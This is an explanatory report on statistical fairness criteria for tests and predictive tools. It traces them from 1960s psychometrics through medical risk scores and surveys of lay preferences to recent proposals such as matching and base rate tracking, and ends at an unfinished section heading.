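American psychologists had much of this argument decades before the machine learning literature existed. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by federally funded universities and larger employers, people began to ask whether these institutions' tests were discriminatory. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes an early dispute over Leon Myart, a Black man whom Motorola turned down for a job after a five-minute screening test. An examiner for the state of Illinois found that the test took no account of the disadvantages some groups faced. On appeal, the Illinois Supreme Court found that Myart had passed, so it didn't rule on whether the test was fair.

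An institution can hurt applicants by rejecting people who would succeed or by accepting people who then fail, sometimes after years of work. The failures also hurt the institution. When places are limited, accepting one person means rejecting another. Psychologists proposed several rules for judging whether an institution had distributed these mistakes fairly.

#### Three rules

Let R be a person's test score and Y their later performance, such as college grades. Let *m* be the lowest performance that counts as success, and *t*(*g*) the cut-off score for group *g*.

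T. Anne Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a performance for members of a group. An unbiased test, in her sense, satisfies

E(Y | R = *r*, G = *g*) = E(Y | R = *r*)

for every score and group. This is the *regression rule*, named after the method of fitting a line that predicts grades from scores. A single line must work for every group. Hutchinson and Mitchell match the rule to sufficiency, although the two are equivalent only when scores and performance follow a normal distribution. Otherwise, groups could have the same average performance at each score but different chances of success.

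Cleary compared Black and white students' SAT scores with their college grades at three integrated colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. This is also bias under Cleary's definition, though not in the direction the test's critics expected.

Robert Thorndike replied in 1971 that a fair institution should select people from each group in proportion to the number who could succeed. His *constant ratio rule* requires

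P(R ≥ *t*(*g*) | G = *g*) / P(Y ≥ *m* | G = *g*)

to be the same for every group. If 50% of one group and 80% of another could succeed, the institution should select them in the ratio 50 to 80. In the two-by-two table, this divides everyone selected by everyone who would succeed, without asking whether they are the same people. Hutchinson and Mitchell found no common modern metric that matches it.

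Nancy Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, an early-1970s report for the American College Testing Program, proposed the *equal opportunity rule*. It requires

P(R ≥ *t*(*g*) | Y ≥ *m*, G = *g*)

to be the same for every group, so that applicants who could succeed have equal chances of selection. This is the metric that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 under the same name, equal true positive rates.

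One of Cole's examples shows how far apart the rules are. A college has 100 places, 100 minority applicants and 400 majority applicants. The test predicts performance equally well for both groups, but 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed. Cole assumes that scores and performance are normally distributed, which is enough to work out the success rates as well:

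| | Regression rule | Constant ratio rule | Equal opportunity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants selected | 4.5% | 13.3% | 16.4% |
| Majority applicants selected | 23.9% | 21.6% | 20.9% |
| Minority applicants selected, among those who would succeed | 10% | 27% | 32% |
| Majority applicants selected, among those who would succeed | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| Minority students who succeed, among those selected | 74% | 63% | 61% |
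| Majority students who succeed, among those selected | 76% | 77% | 78% |

Under the regression rule, selected students from both groups are about equally likely to succeed, but a minority applicant who would succeed is roughly a quarter as likely to be selected as a majority applicant who would succeed. The equal opportunity rule removes that difference but creates a 17-point gap between the two groups' success rates among selected students.

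Cole sorted the rules by whose interests they serve, an approach that recent writers have repeated. She held that the regression rule mainly serves the institution, because it admits the people with the best predicted results, while Thorndike's rule and her own serve the applicant. She thought the institution was also the main beneficiary of a rule based on the work of Robert Guion, who in 1966 called it unfair when people with equal chances of success had unequal chances of being hired. This "employer's" rule sets one minimum chance of success for everyone, much like the single cut-off that Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend for courts.

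Cole's strongest argument concerned groups for which the test predicts poorly. Under the regression rule, the predicted results of a group's members cluster around the average, so few of them look outstanding. In one of her examples, the college would select no minority applicants, even though 16% of them could succeed. Cole thought the institution should bear the consequences of failing to find a better test, much as Hardt and colleagues later argued about lenders. Her rule requires the institution to select more people from a group that it predicts badly.

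Cole also calculated how much the overall success rate of the people selected would fall if her rule replaced the employer's. In the two examples with the largest drops, it fell from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%. She considered this acceptable for most colleges and many employers, especially public ones, but acknowledged that institutions investing heavily in each person have more reason to avoid failures.

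#### An early impossibility result

In 1971, Richard Darlington restated the competing ideas as limits on the correlation between a person's group and their test score. Suppose the correlation between group and performance is 0.2 and the correlation between test score and performance is 0.5. The permitted correlation between group and score is then:

| Idea of fairness | Calculation | Permitted correlation |
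|---|---|---|
| Regression rule | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Constant ratio rule | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score among people who perform equally | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No link between group and score | 0 | 0 |

The third row corresponds to separation, and Cole pointed out that her rule satisfies it. Under the regression rule, scores on a less accurate test may differ more between groups, but under the third rule they must differ less. Darlington proved that the first three ideas agree only if the test predicts perfectly or performance is unrelated to group. Chouldechova, and Kleinberg and colleagues, rediscovered essentially the same conflict 45 years later. These correlations translate exactly into today's metrics only for normally distributed data.

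Darlington noticed that Thorndike's rule falls midway between the other two. He doubted this would make it popular, since a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

#### Why Petersen and Novick turned to utilities

In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick reviewed the rules for a special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. They asked whether each rule for selecting people who would succeed also worked for rejecting people who would fail. If it is unfair to select people who would succeed at a higher rate in one group than in another, it seems equally unfair to reject people who would fail at different rates.

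Under Thorndike's rule, a college's selections can be fair while its rejections are unfair. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B would succeed, and the college selects 40% of A and 16% of B. The ratio of selections to potential successes is 0.8 in both groups, so the selections are fair. But the college rejects 60% of A, where 50% would fail, and 84% of B, where 80% would fail. The ratios of rejections to potential failures are 1.2 and 1.05, so the rejections are unfair. Petersen and Novick showed that selections and rejections can both be fair only if the groups have equal base rates or the college selects exactly as many people from each group as would succeed.

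Petersen and Novick also considered the conditions now called equalized odds and sufficiency, but rejected both because they thought each could hold only in unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that part of this reasoning was wrong. Petersen and Novick claimed that equalized odds requires equal base rates, but the first court example in this report satisfies it with base rates of 50% and 20%. (A list in Hutchinson and Mitchell's paper mislabels equalized odds as sufficiency, but their table labels it correctly.)

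Their broader complaint doesn't depend on this error. They thought that group parity rules could approve the discrimination they were meant to correct, and that such rules hid the real question of how much to compensate disadvantaged people. They wanted institutions to state what each result was worth and then choose the policy with the highest expected value, which could include the social value of reducing disadvantage.

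*An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection* (Petersen, 1976) developed the mathematics for a *threshold utility* model, in which the value of selecting someone depends on whether they clear the pass mark, not on how far above or below it they score. Suppose a college values a successful student at 1 unit, a failure at −1 and a rejection at 0. It should select anyone with a chance of success above 50%. If it values a successful student from a disadvantaged group at 1.5 units, the cut-off for that group falls to 40%, where the expected gain (0.4 × 1.5) equals the expected loss (0.6 × 1).

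Unlike Cole's rule, this lets the college choose the size of the preference, but the college can't derive the 1.5 from the mathematics. Two colleges that agree on every applicant's chances can reach different decisions because they put different values on success.

A preference is also easier to attack when it is stated openly. In 1981, the United States Employment Service began ranking each test taker against others in the same ethnic group, a practice called race-norming. After a long controversy, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it. The Act also prohibits different cut-offs by race on employment tests, so an American employer cannot lawfully use them to satisfy Cole's rule or to carry out a utility calculation.

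Hutchinson and Mitchell report that research on formal definitions of test fairness almost stopped after 1976. In 2001, Cole called its results "ultimately disappointing" because nobody had found a generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair.

One outcome-conditioned check did become routine. Test designers look for *differential item functioning*, where people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. This check avoids much of the earlier dispute because designers can examine or drop a single question without deciding whom a college should admit. Like audits of courts, it conditions on something nobody observes directly. Designers usually measure ability by the score on the whole test, so they can miss a bias that runs through every question.

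### Medicine

When a prediction guides a patient's treatment, a false negative leaves an illness untreated and a false positive exposes the patient to side effects for no benefit. Both errors usually harm patients. That changes the argument about equal error rates, because lowering the threshold for treatment to miss fewer illnesses also exposes other patients in the same group to needless treatment.

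Suppose doctors treat anyone with at least a 10% risk of cancer because, at that level, the expected benefits and harms of treatment balance. The risk estimates are accurate, and there are 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 20% risk (treated) | 500 | 100 |
| Patients with a 4% risk (not treated) | 500 | 900 |
| Patients with cancer | 120 | 56 |
| Patients with cancer whom doctors treat | 100 (83%) | 20 (36%) |

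A patient with cancer is much less likely to get treatment in group B, where cancer is less common. To raise B's true positive rate (the share of patients with cancer who are treated) to 83%, doctors would have to treat about 667 of its low-risk patients, of whom about 640 don't have cancer. Each of the 667 could expect more harm than benefit from treatment, so equalizing true positive rates would make group B worse off.

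Bushway and colleagues, who reject outcome-conditioned tests for bail, think such a gap matters more here. A tumor is malignant or benign before anyone tests it, so a perfect test is possible in principle, and a more accurate test could let doctors treat more of group B's cancers without harming its healthy patients. They therefore see the gap as a reason to improve the test. This is a sensible use of the metric for diagnosis, but it applies less well to forecasts, such as whether a healthy person will have a heart attack within ten years, because better data can't remove all uncertainty about the future.

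Paulus and Kent, whose 2020 paper Bushway and colleagues cite, instead separate decisions in which patients generally want the same result from decisions in which the best result depends on the patient. They argue that fairness metrics belong with the first kind, such as sharing out a scarce treatment from which everyone could benefit. When a doctor is weighing benefits and harms for one patient, the patient needs an accurate prediction, and the concern is whether the model is wrong more often, or in a worse direction, for some groups. By this standard, the cancer example raises no problem of fairness, but it would if hospitals had only 600 treatments and the groups were competing for them.

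#### When cost stood in for need

The best-known medical audit, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), studied software that helped a large American hospital choose patients for an extra-care program with limited places. The program offered patients with complex needs more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The software gave each patient a risk score and automatically identified those in the top 3% for enrollment.

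The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

The software was quite accurate at its task of predicting how much each patient's care would cost. At a given score, Black and white patients had similar costs. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The developer had used cost as a measure of need, so the score underestimated Black patients' need.

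Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the developer to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The fault lay in the outcome that the software predicted, so fixing it did not require setting a different cut-off for each race or drawing lots.

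This was a decision-conditioned check, since it compared people with the same score. It was practical because the hospital had health records for patients whether or not they entered the program. The same check with cost as the outcome would have shown almost nothing wrong.

The audit therefore gives little support to decision-conditioned metrics in general. An auditor could instead have compared Black and white patients with the same illnesses, and would probably have found lower scores for the Black patients. Both comparisons require a measure of illness that is separate from cost. Courts have no separate measure of crime when their only record of it is arrests.

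## Who should choose, and what do affected people prefer?

If the right metric depends on whose viewpoint counts, someone has to decide whose viewpoint that is. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, argue that because predictions affect ordinary people's lives, the best metric for a setting is the one that matches people's own idea of fairness. Experiments on what people consider fair have produced conflicting results, and most offered participants only one of the two kinds of metric.

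### Judging ten people at a time

Srivastava and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with 100 for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each participant answered up to 20 questions. Each question showed ten invented people, with their race, gender and actual outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. A program chose each question to narrow down which of four metrics best explained the participant's answers.

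| Metric that fits a participant's answers | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| None with confidence | 14% | 24% |

In the crime scenario, most participants compared how many people in each group the algorithm labeled, regardless of what those people later did. A typical explanation was "It expected only black females to reoffend." The researchers had expected most people to care about error rates.

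Statistical parity is also the easiest metric to see in a picture of ten people. In a smaller test that showed participants all the metrics already calculated, 17 of 20 still followed statistical parity in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 did for skin cancer, though the paper describes a majority. The main test also left out equal false positive rates, the comparison at the center of ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS. When the researchers added that metric and removed statistical parity, the program couldn't confidently match most participants to any metric.

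### Choosing between two flawed models

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, reached a different result by making people choose between metrics directly. They asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to imagine a city that wanted to use a model for bail decisions. Each participant compared two models. One treated Black and white defendants equally in one respect but not in another, and the second did the reverse.

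Between 54% and 57% of participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, and 15% to 18% preferred the reverse, depending on which race was worse off. Most chose equal false positive rates even though that model had a larger gap in accuracy (79% and 53%) than the other model had in false positive rates (45% and 24%). Participants also preferred equal false positive rates to equal rates of bail, by 47% to 16%, but only when white defendants were worse off.

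Harrison and colleagues suggest that the first result may help explain the anger about COMPAS, because its makers had defended it as equally accurate. But overall accuracy is not a decision-conditioned metric, and in the first court example the groups had equal accuracy but very different positive predictive values. The experiment shows that people preferred ProPublica's metric to equal accuracy, but not whether they would have preferred it to predictive parity, the metric on which Northpointe's defense was strongest.

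Many participants disliked both options. Of those who compared false positive rates with accuracy, 66% to 80% preferred a human judge to either model. Some also distinguished between equal error rates and low error rates. One thought a model was unbiased but had a high error rate, because it was "mistakenly denying bail to 35% of Whites and African Americans." The 35% was a false positive rate, so it applied only to defendants who would have come to their trial. The participant may have been using shorthand or may have overlooked this restriction.

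### Do people want to equalize the worst mistakes?

Under the fairness tree, auditors look first at the mistakes that do the most harm. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, tested whether laypeople think this way. Each of their 213 American participants considered one of three systems, which predicted who needed intensive care, recognized the faces of medical staff, or detected fraudulent rent payments. They chose between a model with equal false discovery rates and one with equal rates of positive predictions, then compared the one they preferred with a model with equal false omission rates. Finally, they rated the harm from each kind of mistake as low (0), medium (1) or high (2).

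The participants judged harms sensibly, but their ratings had no significant correlation with the metrics they preferred. On average, they rated the harm to the patient at 1.9 for missing a need for intensive care and 1.1 for predicting a need that wasn't there. For face recognition, they thought letting a stranger use a medical device was worse than locking out a nurse. Yet white participants leaned more toward equal false discovery rates for intensive care than for fraud, although a false positive was the less serious mistake in intensive care.

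This suggests that an agency can't infer people's preferred metric from their views about harm, or the reverse. It doesn't refute the fairness tree, which is advice about what to measure, not a theory of what people prefer.

### Screening calls about children

When someone reports suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses records such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public assistance.

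Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 people for about 90 minutes each about a similar tool with invented cases. Eight were social work students, five of them with experience in the job, and four were parents. For each of five characteristics, including the family's race and the child's age, the researchers asked about three possible requirements:

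| Requirement | Share of answers in favor |
|---|---|
| Equal false positive and false negative rates (equalized odds) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Equal shares of cases labeled high-risk (statistical parity) | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| The tool ignores the characteristic | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Each participant gave the same answer about equalized odds for all five characteristics, so the 67% represents eight people. Many participants objected to statistical parity because real risks differ between groups. Only three wanted it for the child's age, since several thought younger children were in more danger.

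Support for equalized odds was also weaker than it appears from the numbers. The interviewers described it as equally accurate at identifying low-risk and high-risk cases, and several participants seem to have been endorsing accuracy. Most participants opposed making the tool worse for one group to match another, the levelling-down objection to post-processing. One participant rejected equalized odds for this reason, while another endorsed it but raised the same objection.

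### Changing people's minds with a questionnaire

Preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) gave 109 science and engineering students in a Zurich laboratory a scenario about an agency that offers job coaching. Some of the students first had to think about who benefits and who deserves to.

The 54 students in the unguided group simply chose one of four metrics. The 55 in the guided group first chose a table showing who gains from coaching: everyone who gets it, only those who then find a job, or everyone the agency classifies correctly. They then decided whether all job seekers had an equal claim to that benefit or only those who would find a job after coaching. Their two answers determined the metric. The paper's figures imply these counts:

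| Metric | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 | 6 |
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 |
| Statistical parity | 14 | 8 |
| Equal share of the whole group who get coaching and find a job | 4 | 10 |

The guidance clearly changed the results, but it may not have changed anyone's mind. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to equal opportunity, so half of the guided students would have ended up there if they had answered at random. The actual share was 56%. Kandul and colleagues emphasize the last row instead and report a z-score of 3.28 for it, but these counts give only about 1.7, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

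The scenario's published rates also contain a familiar mistake. According to the paper, 88% of white job seekers got coaching, 69% got coaching and found a job, and the agency coached 78% of those who would find a job with its help. The last two figures imply that about 88% of white job seekers would find a job with coaching and only about 12% would not, yet 19% got coaching and found no job. Either the published 88% is really the base rate (the share who would find a job with coaching), or the 78% is really the positive predictive value (69 divided by 88). The mistake doesn't explain the students' choices, because they chose before calculating any rates.

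### Did it matter whom they asked?

The experiments offered people very different options:

| Study | Participants | Outcome-conditioned option | Decision-conditioned option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 200 online workers | equal false negative rates | equal false discovery rates |
| Harrison and colleagues | 502 online workers | equal false positive rates | none |
| Haider and colleagues | 213 online participants | none | equal false discovery rates, equal false omission rates |
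| Cheng and colleagues | 12 students and parents | equalized odds | none |
| Kandul and colleagues | 109 students | equal opportunity | none |

Only Srivastava and colleagues offered both kinds of metric. In their crime scenario, four people's choices matched the outcome-conditioned metric and two people's matched the decision-conditioned one. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about which kind people prefer.

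These studies also provide little evidence about whether people in different roles prefer different metrics. In the child-welfare study, six of the eight students and two of the four parents supported equalized odds. The researchers found no difference between the roles, but 12 people are too few to rule one out. They recruited the parents through social media and parent groups, so the parents had not necessarily faced an investigation. Nobody in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment had a personal stake in the result, and the researchers found no significant differences by race, gender, age, education or politics.

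Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that people's politics and personal experience of bail decisions influenced which facts they thought a bail algorithm could fairly use. The study didn't address which error rates should match, but it suggests that an oversight board's conclusions could depend on who sits on it. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024), published by the Brookings Institution, describes it as unclear whether views differ between demographic groups. None of these experiments compared detainees with judges, so the claim that defendants care about false positive rates and judges about predictive values remains untested.

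Most participants understood the charts reasonably well. In Haider and colleagues' study, about 90% correctly answered at least half of four questions about the charts, and the researchers excluded most of those who didn't. Harrison and colleagues report that a majority could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. But reading a chart is easier than understanding what a fairness requirement would do. In the child-welfare interviews, some people took "Should a fair algorithm have equal rates?" to ask whether equal rates were enough for fairness, others whether they were necessary, and others whether someone should force the algorithm to produce them. People in the last group could answer "no" without objecting to equal rates that arose naturally.

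### How public bodies choose

Official guidance usually gives the choice to the project team. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) tells developers to first imagine which groups a system could hurt and how. It distinguishes six kinds of harm, including *allocation harm*, where a system unfairly withholds something such as a loan, and *quality-of-service harm*, where it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The team then uses a fairness tree to choose a metric and compares the groups on it.

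This order makes sense because the team has to describe the harm before it sees which metric its model passes. The handbook also says that finding bias takes effort from many stakeholders. But a benefits office and a claimant could describe the same harm and still disagree about whether to measure it among people who share an outcome or people who share a decision.

The Alan Turing Institute's workbook on AI fairness puts more weight on openness. It calls for teams to publish a plain-language explanation of their fairness criteria so that affected people can examine the choice. Publication lets those people challenge specific criteria, although it doesn't give them a vote.

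Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, propose letting stakeholders negotiate a mixture of metrics. They express each of eight metrics as a ratio between a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one, with 1 meaning parity. The developer then trains the model to minimize

prediction error − λ × (*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*₈*R*₈)

where *R*₁ to *R*₈ are the ratios, the weights *w* show how much the stakeholders care about each one, and λ sets the importance of fairness relative to accuracy. A civil rights group might put all its weight on equal rates of high-risk predictions, while a police department might prefer equal treatment of people with similar records. The parties can try different weights and see what each compromise costs.

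The proposal shows the trade-offs but doesn't specify who takes part or how much influence each party has. The stakeholders in the paper's examples are imaginary, and the researchers assigned them preferences based on other literature. None of the eight metrics is decision-conditioned, so anyone who shared Northpointe's view would have no suitable metric to give weight to. In the COMPAS example, the error-rate formulas also cover only people who reoffend, so they leave out the false positive rate.

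The trade-offs in that example are doubtful too. The model predicts reoffending with 96.6% accuracy before any adjustment for fairness, whereas COMPAS's own labels were right for about 65% of the defendants in ProPublica's table. Accuracy that high suggests the model had information from after the defendants' release. Stakeholders who relied on its trade-off curves could badly misjudge how much accuracy a compromise would sacrifice.

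### What the law requires

No law in force in 2026 appears to require equal error rates or equal predictive values. The best-known official benchmark, the US government's four-fifths guideline of 1978, compares selection rates. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate, officials generally treat the gap as evidence of discrimination, though the employer can try to rebut it.

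The guideline is for employment, but applying it to the first court example shows how much it differs from both kinds of metric. The court releases 50% of group A and 68% of group B. The ratio is 74%, so the court fails the guideline even though it satisfies equalized odds exactly. Aequitas applies a similar 80% limit to error rates and predictive values, but that limit has no legal force.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools also requires comparing groups' selection rates or, for tools that produce scores, the share of each group scoring above the median. The European Union's AI Act requires checks for bias in the data behind high-risk systems but doesn't name a fairness metric. Amsterdam's handbook lists 20 protected characteristics, such as nationality and disability, based on Dutch and EU law. The list identifies which groups to compare but not which rates should match.

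### Should affected people decide?

The practical argument for participation is that affected people know things designers don't. Cheng and colleagues describe a tool for scheduling school start times in Boston that was meant to cut bus costs, improve racial equity and suit children's sleep. Its designers overlooked the burden on families with children at several schools, especially low-income parents with inflexible working hours, and the city never adopted it. The designers could not have found this problem through their choice of error rate.

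Another argument, from legitimacy, is that people who have to live under a rule have some claim to a say in it, especially when experts disagree and the law doesn't settle the question. They don't have to be right to have this claim, just as voters don't have to be economists to have a say over taxes. But the argument applies only to people whom the rule governs, so a majority of online workers has no authority to choose a metric for the courts of Broward County.

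The main objection is that a preference for a metric doesn't make it fair. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticizes Srivastava and colleagues for calling their work descriptive while assuming that people are good judges of fairness. They do need that assumption, because they infer which metric is most appropriate from what people think is fair. People may also favor themselves. One participant in Harrison and colleagues' study chose a model because it was more accurate for white Americans like themselves. A vote in a sample that was 76% white could turn such preferences into a policy that Black defendants would have good reason to reject.

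Participation is therefore more useful for some questions than for others. Haider and colleagues' participants could tell which mistakes were worse, but people who have been through an investigation or a night in jail would know far more about those harms, so an agency should ask them. It could also ask about the denominator without using statistical terms, such as whether to compare all innocent families or all the families it investigated. The agency should weigh the answers, but it would still have to defend its decision to people who disagreed. In child welfare, someone would also have to speak for the children, because missed reports hurt them most and they are often too young to take part.

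Harrison and colleagues doubt that a survey could produce a consensus. They recommend that data scientists disclose their choices and let experts and the public debate whether to use the model at all. Many of their participants preferred a human judge, an option that a consultation only about metrics would leave out.

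## Can the choice between the two be avoided?

Like the participants who preferred a human judge to either model, several researchers reject the choice between the two kinds of metric. Some revise the metrics so that they no longer conflict, some replace parity with a measure of people's welfare, and others doubt that comparing groups is the right place to start. Most of these proposals fix a weakness of the standard metrics, but someone still has to decide which people have equal claims or whose losses count.

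### Comparing only similar people

In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) tries to reconcile equalized odds and predictive parity through *matching*, a statistical technique for building two groups that are alike in their other recorded characteristics, such as age and criminal record. The auditor then calculates the usual rates only for the matched groups.

The court in the earlier example detained everyone with a 60% risk of rearrest and released everyone with a 20% risk. Its false positive rates were 33% in group A and 11% in group B, because more of A's defendants were high-risk. To match the groups, an auditor could keep 200 high-risk and 600 low-risk defendants from each. Both matched groups have a false positive rate of 14%, a false negative rate of 50% and a positive predictive value of 60%. The court passes both modified metrics, which seems right, since it treated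 equally risky people alike.

The first court example turns out differently. Suppose that court simply detains everyone with a prior record. Matching keeps 320 people with a record and 500 without one from each group:

| | A: everyone | B: everyone | A: matched | B: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 14% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 28% | 16% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

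The court now fails both metrics, and by both it appears too hard on B. It treats a prior record the same way in both groups, although a record is weaker evidence of risk in B. Matching has removed the disagreement about whether the court is fair, but the court still can't satisfy both metrics at once, because 43% of the matched people in A would be rearrested and only 23% of those in B. The impossibility result applies to matched groups too, unless the matched characteristics explain the whole difference in base rates.

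Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried the idea on a version of ProPublica's data. They matched Black and white defendants in several ways and measured the gaps between them, in percentage points:

| Defendants compared | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
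| Everyone | 22 | 20 | 5 |
| Pairs with the same sex, age, prior convictions and charge | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Battery charges, unmatched | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Battery charges, matched on sex, age range and prior convictions | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Theft charges, unmatched | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Theft charges, matched on sex, age range and prior convictions | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Matching shrank the gaps in error rates considerably, but Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate in every comparison. The matched defendants were also unrepresentative of the full data. About half had no prior convictions, compared with 29% overall, and some records appeared up to seven times.

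Matching also leaves people out. In the court with two levels of risk, the auditor drops 400 of A's high-risk defendants, including 160 whom the court detained needlessly. Someone who thinks harmless people deserve equal chances of release will object to this, though someone who thinks fairness is about equal risk won't. The result also depends on which characteristics the auditor matches on. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, matching on prior arrests compares Black defendants with white defendants who have done worse things. An auditor who matches on a characteristic accepts it as a legitimate reason for treating people differently, which is much the same decision as choosing the justifier in *Fair equality of chances*.

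### One standard for predictions, another for decisions

In work first appearing in 2022, Beigang argued that the debate confuses the problem of whether a prediction is fair with that of whether the resulting allocation is fair.

One way to use this distinction is to require calibrated scores and, separately, decisions with equal error rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 paper by Reich and Vijaykumar that takes this approach. The approach reconciles calibration with equal error rates, but it does not also achieve predictive parity. In the court that equalized its error rates by lottery, the risk scores stayed calibrated, but the positive predictive values still differed, at 60% and 47%.

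The distinction alone doesn't settle that remaining conflict, because Beigang classifies both equalized odds and predictive parity as standards for predictions. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) argue in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* that fairness applies only to decisions, because a risk model can't treat anyone unfairly until somebody acts on it. They hold the decision-maker responsible for fairness and the model's developer responsible for supplying the necessary information. This division of responsibility clarifies who has to choose a metric, but they still expect the choice to depend on the setting.

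### Tracking the base rate

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a different test for scores, *base rate tracking*. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) defines it as requiring the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, the average scores must be 30 points apart.

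One approach is to require that a tool treat groups differently only as far as their base rates differ. Individual fairness applies the same idea to people and requires similar treatment for similar people. Eva objects that somebody first has to measure how similar two people are, perhaps with another algorithm whose own fairness is then in question. Comparing the base rates of two groups is easier than measuring the similarity of two people.

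Base rate tracking is weaker than calibration. Average scores of 60% and 30% pass, even though both are 10 points too high. Stewart and colleagues prove that it nevertheless conflicts with equalized odds for scores, which requires the average score among people with the same outcome to match across groups. Let x be the average score of people who would not be rearrested and y the average score of those who would:

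- Group A's average is 0.5x + 0.5y.
- Group B's average is 0.8x + 0.2y.
- The difference is 0.3(y − x), which must equal 0.3.

So y − x = 1, which is possible only if x = 0 and y = 1. That is perfect prediction.

Eva also allows a version that compares ratios instead of differences. Stewart and colleagues state that this version also conflicts with equalized odds unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, but they overlook an exception. Suppose half the people who would be rearrested in each group score 1 and everyone else scores 0. The average scores are then 25% and 10%, half the base rates of 50% and 20%, and both balance conditions hold. The exception has little practical value because it requires a score of 0 for everyone who would not be rearrested.

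Base rate tracking therefore belongs with calibration, and an auditor who adopts it usually has to give up equalized odds. It also permits very bad scores. In group A, a tool could give a score of 1 to the 500 people who would not be rearrested and 0 to the 500 who would, and the average score would still match the 50% rearrest rate. Eva offers the test as a necessary condition to use alongside others, so this example is no objection to the proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the condition is even necessary. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people consider this the fairest approach.

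*Reevaluating COMPAS* applies Eva's test to the best-known case. We can roughly check the result with ProPublica's counts by treating a higher-risk label as a score of 1 and a low-risk label as 0. The share labeled higher-risk was 59% among Black defendants and 35% among white defendants, a gap of 24 points, while the base rates were only 12 points apart. COMPAS fails this check, but so would many calibrated scores after a cut-off was applied. For example, the court with two levels of risk had average scores of 40% and 28%, which matched its base rates, but it detained 50% of A and 20% of B.

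### Helping the group a model serves worst

Lazar and Stone offer a standard of fairness that doesn't require equal rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. They argue that using such a model can reinforce existing injustice.

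This avoids the levelling-down objection, because making predictions worse for one group doesn't help the other. It also sometimes makes the choice of metric unnecessary. Suppose better data would let the first court release 60 of the 160 people in B whom it detains needlessly, with no other changes. B's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 12.5% and its positive predictive value would rise from 50% to about 62%, so B would do better on both metrics. The court would no longer satisfy equalized odds, because A's false positive rate would still be 20%, but it would be absurd to keep 60 harmless people in jail to preserve equalized odds.

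The same choice comes up when deciding which group the model serves worse. The first court's decisions are correct for 80% of people in each group, so overall accuracy gives no reason to improve anything. But its detentions are less reliable in group B, and its releases are less reliable in group A. Lazar and Stone's principle also requires a judgment about which sacrifices are unreasonable, and that depends on how much each kind of mistake matters.

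### Does parity serve the decision-maker?

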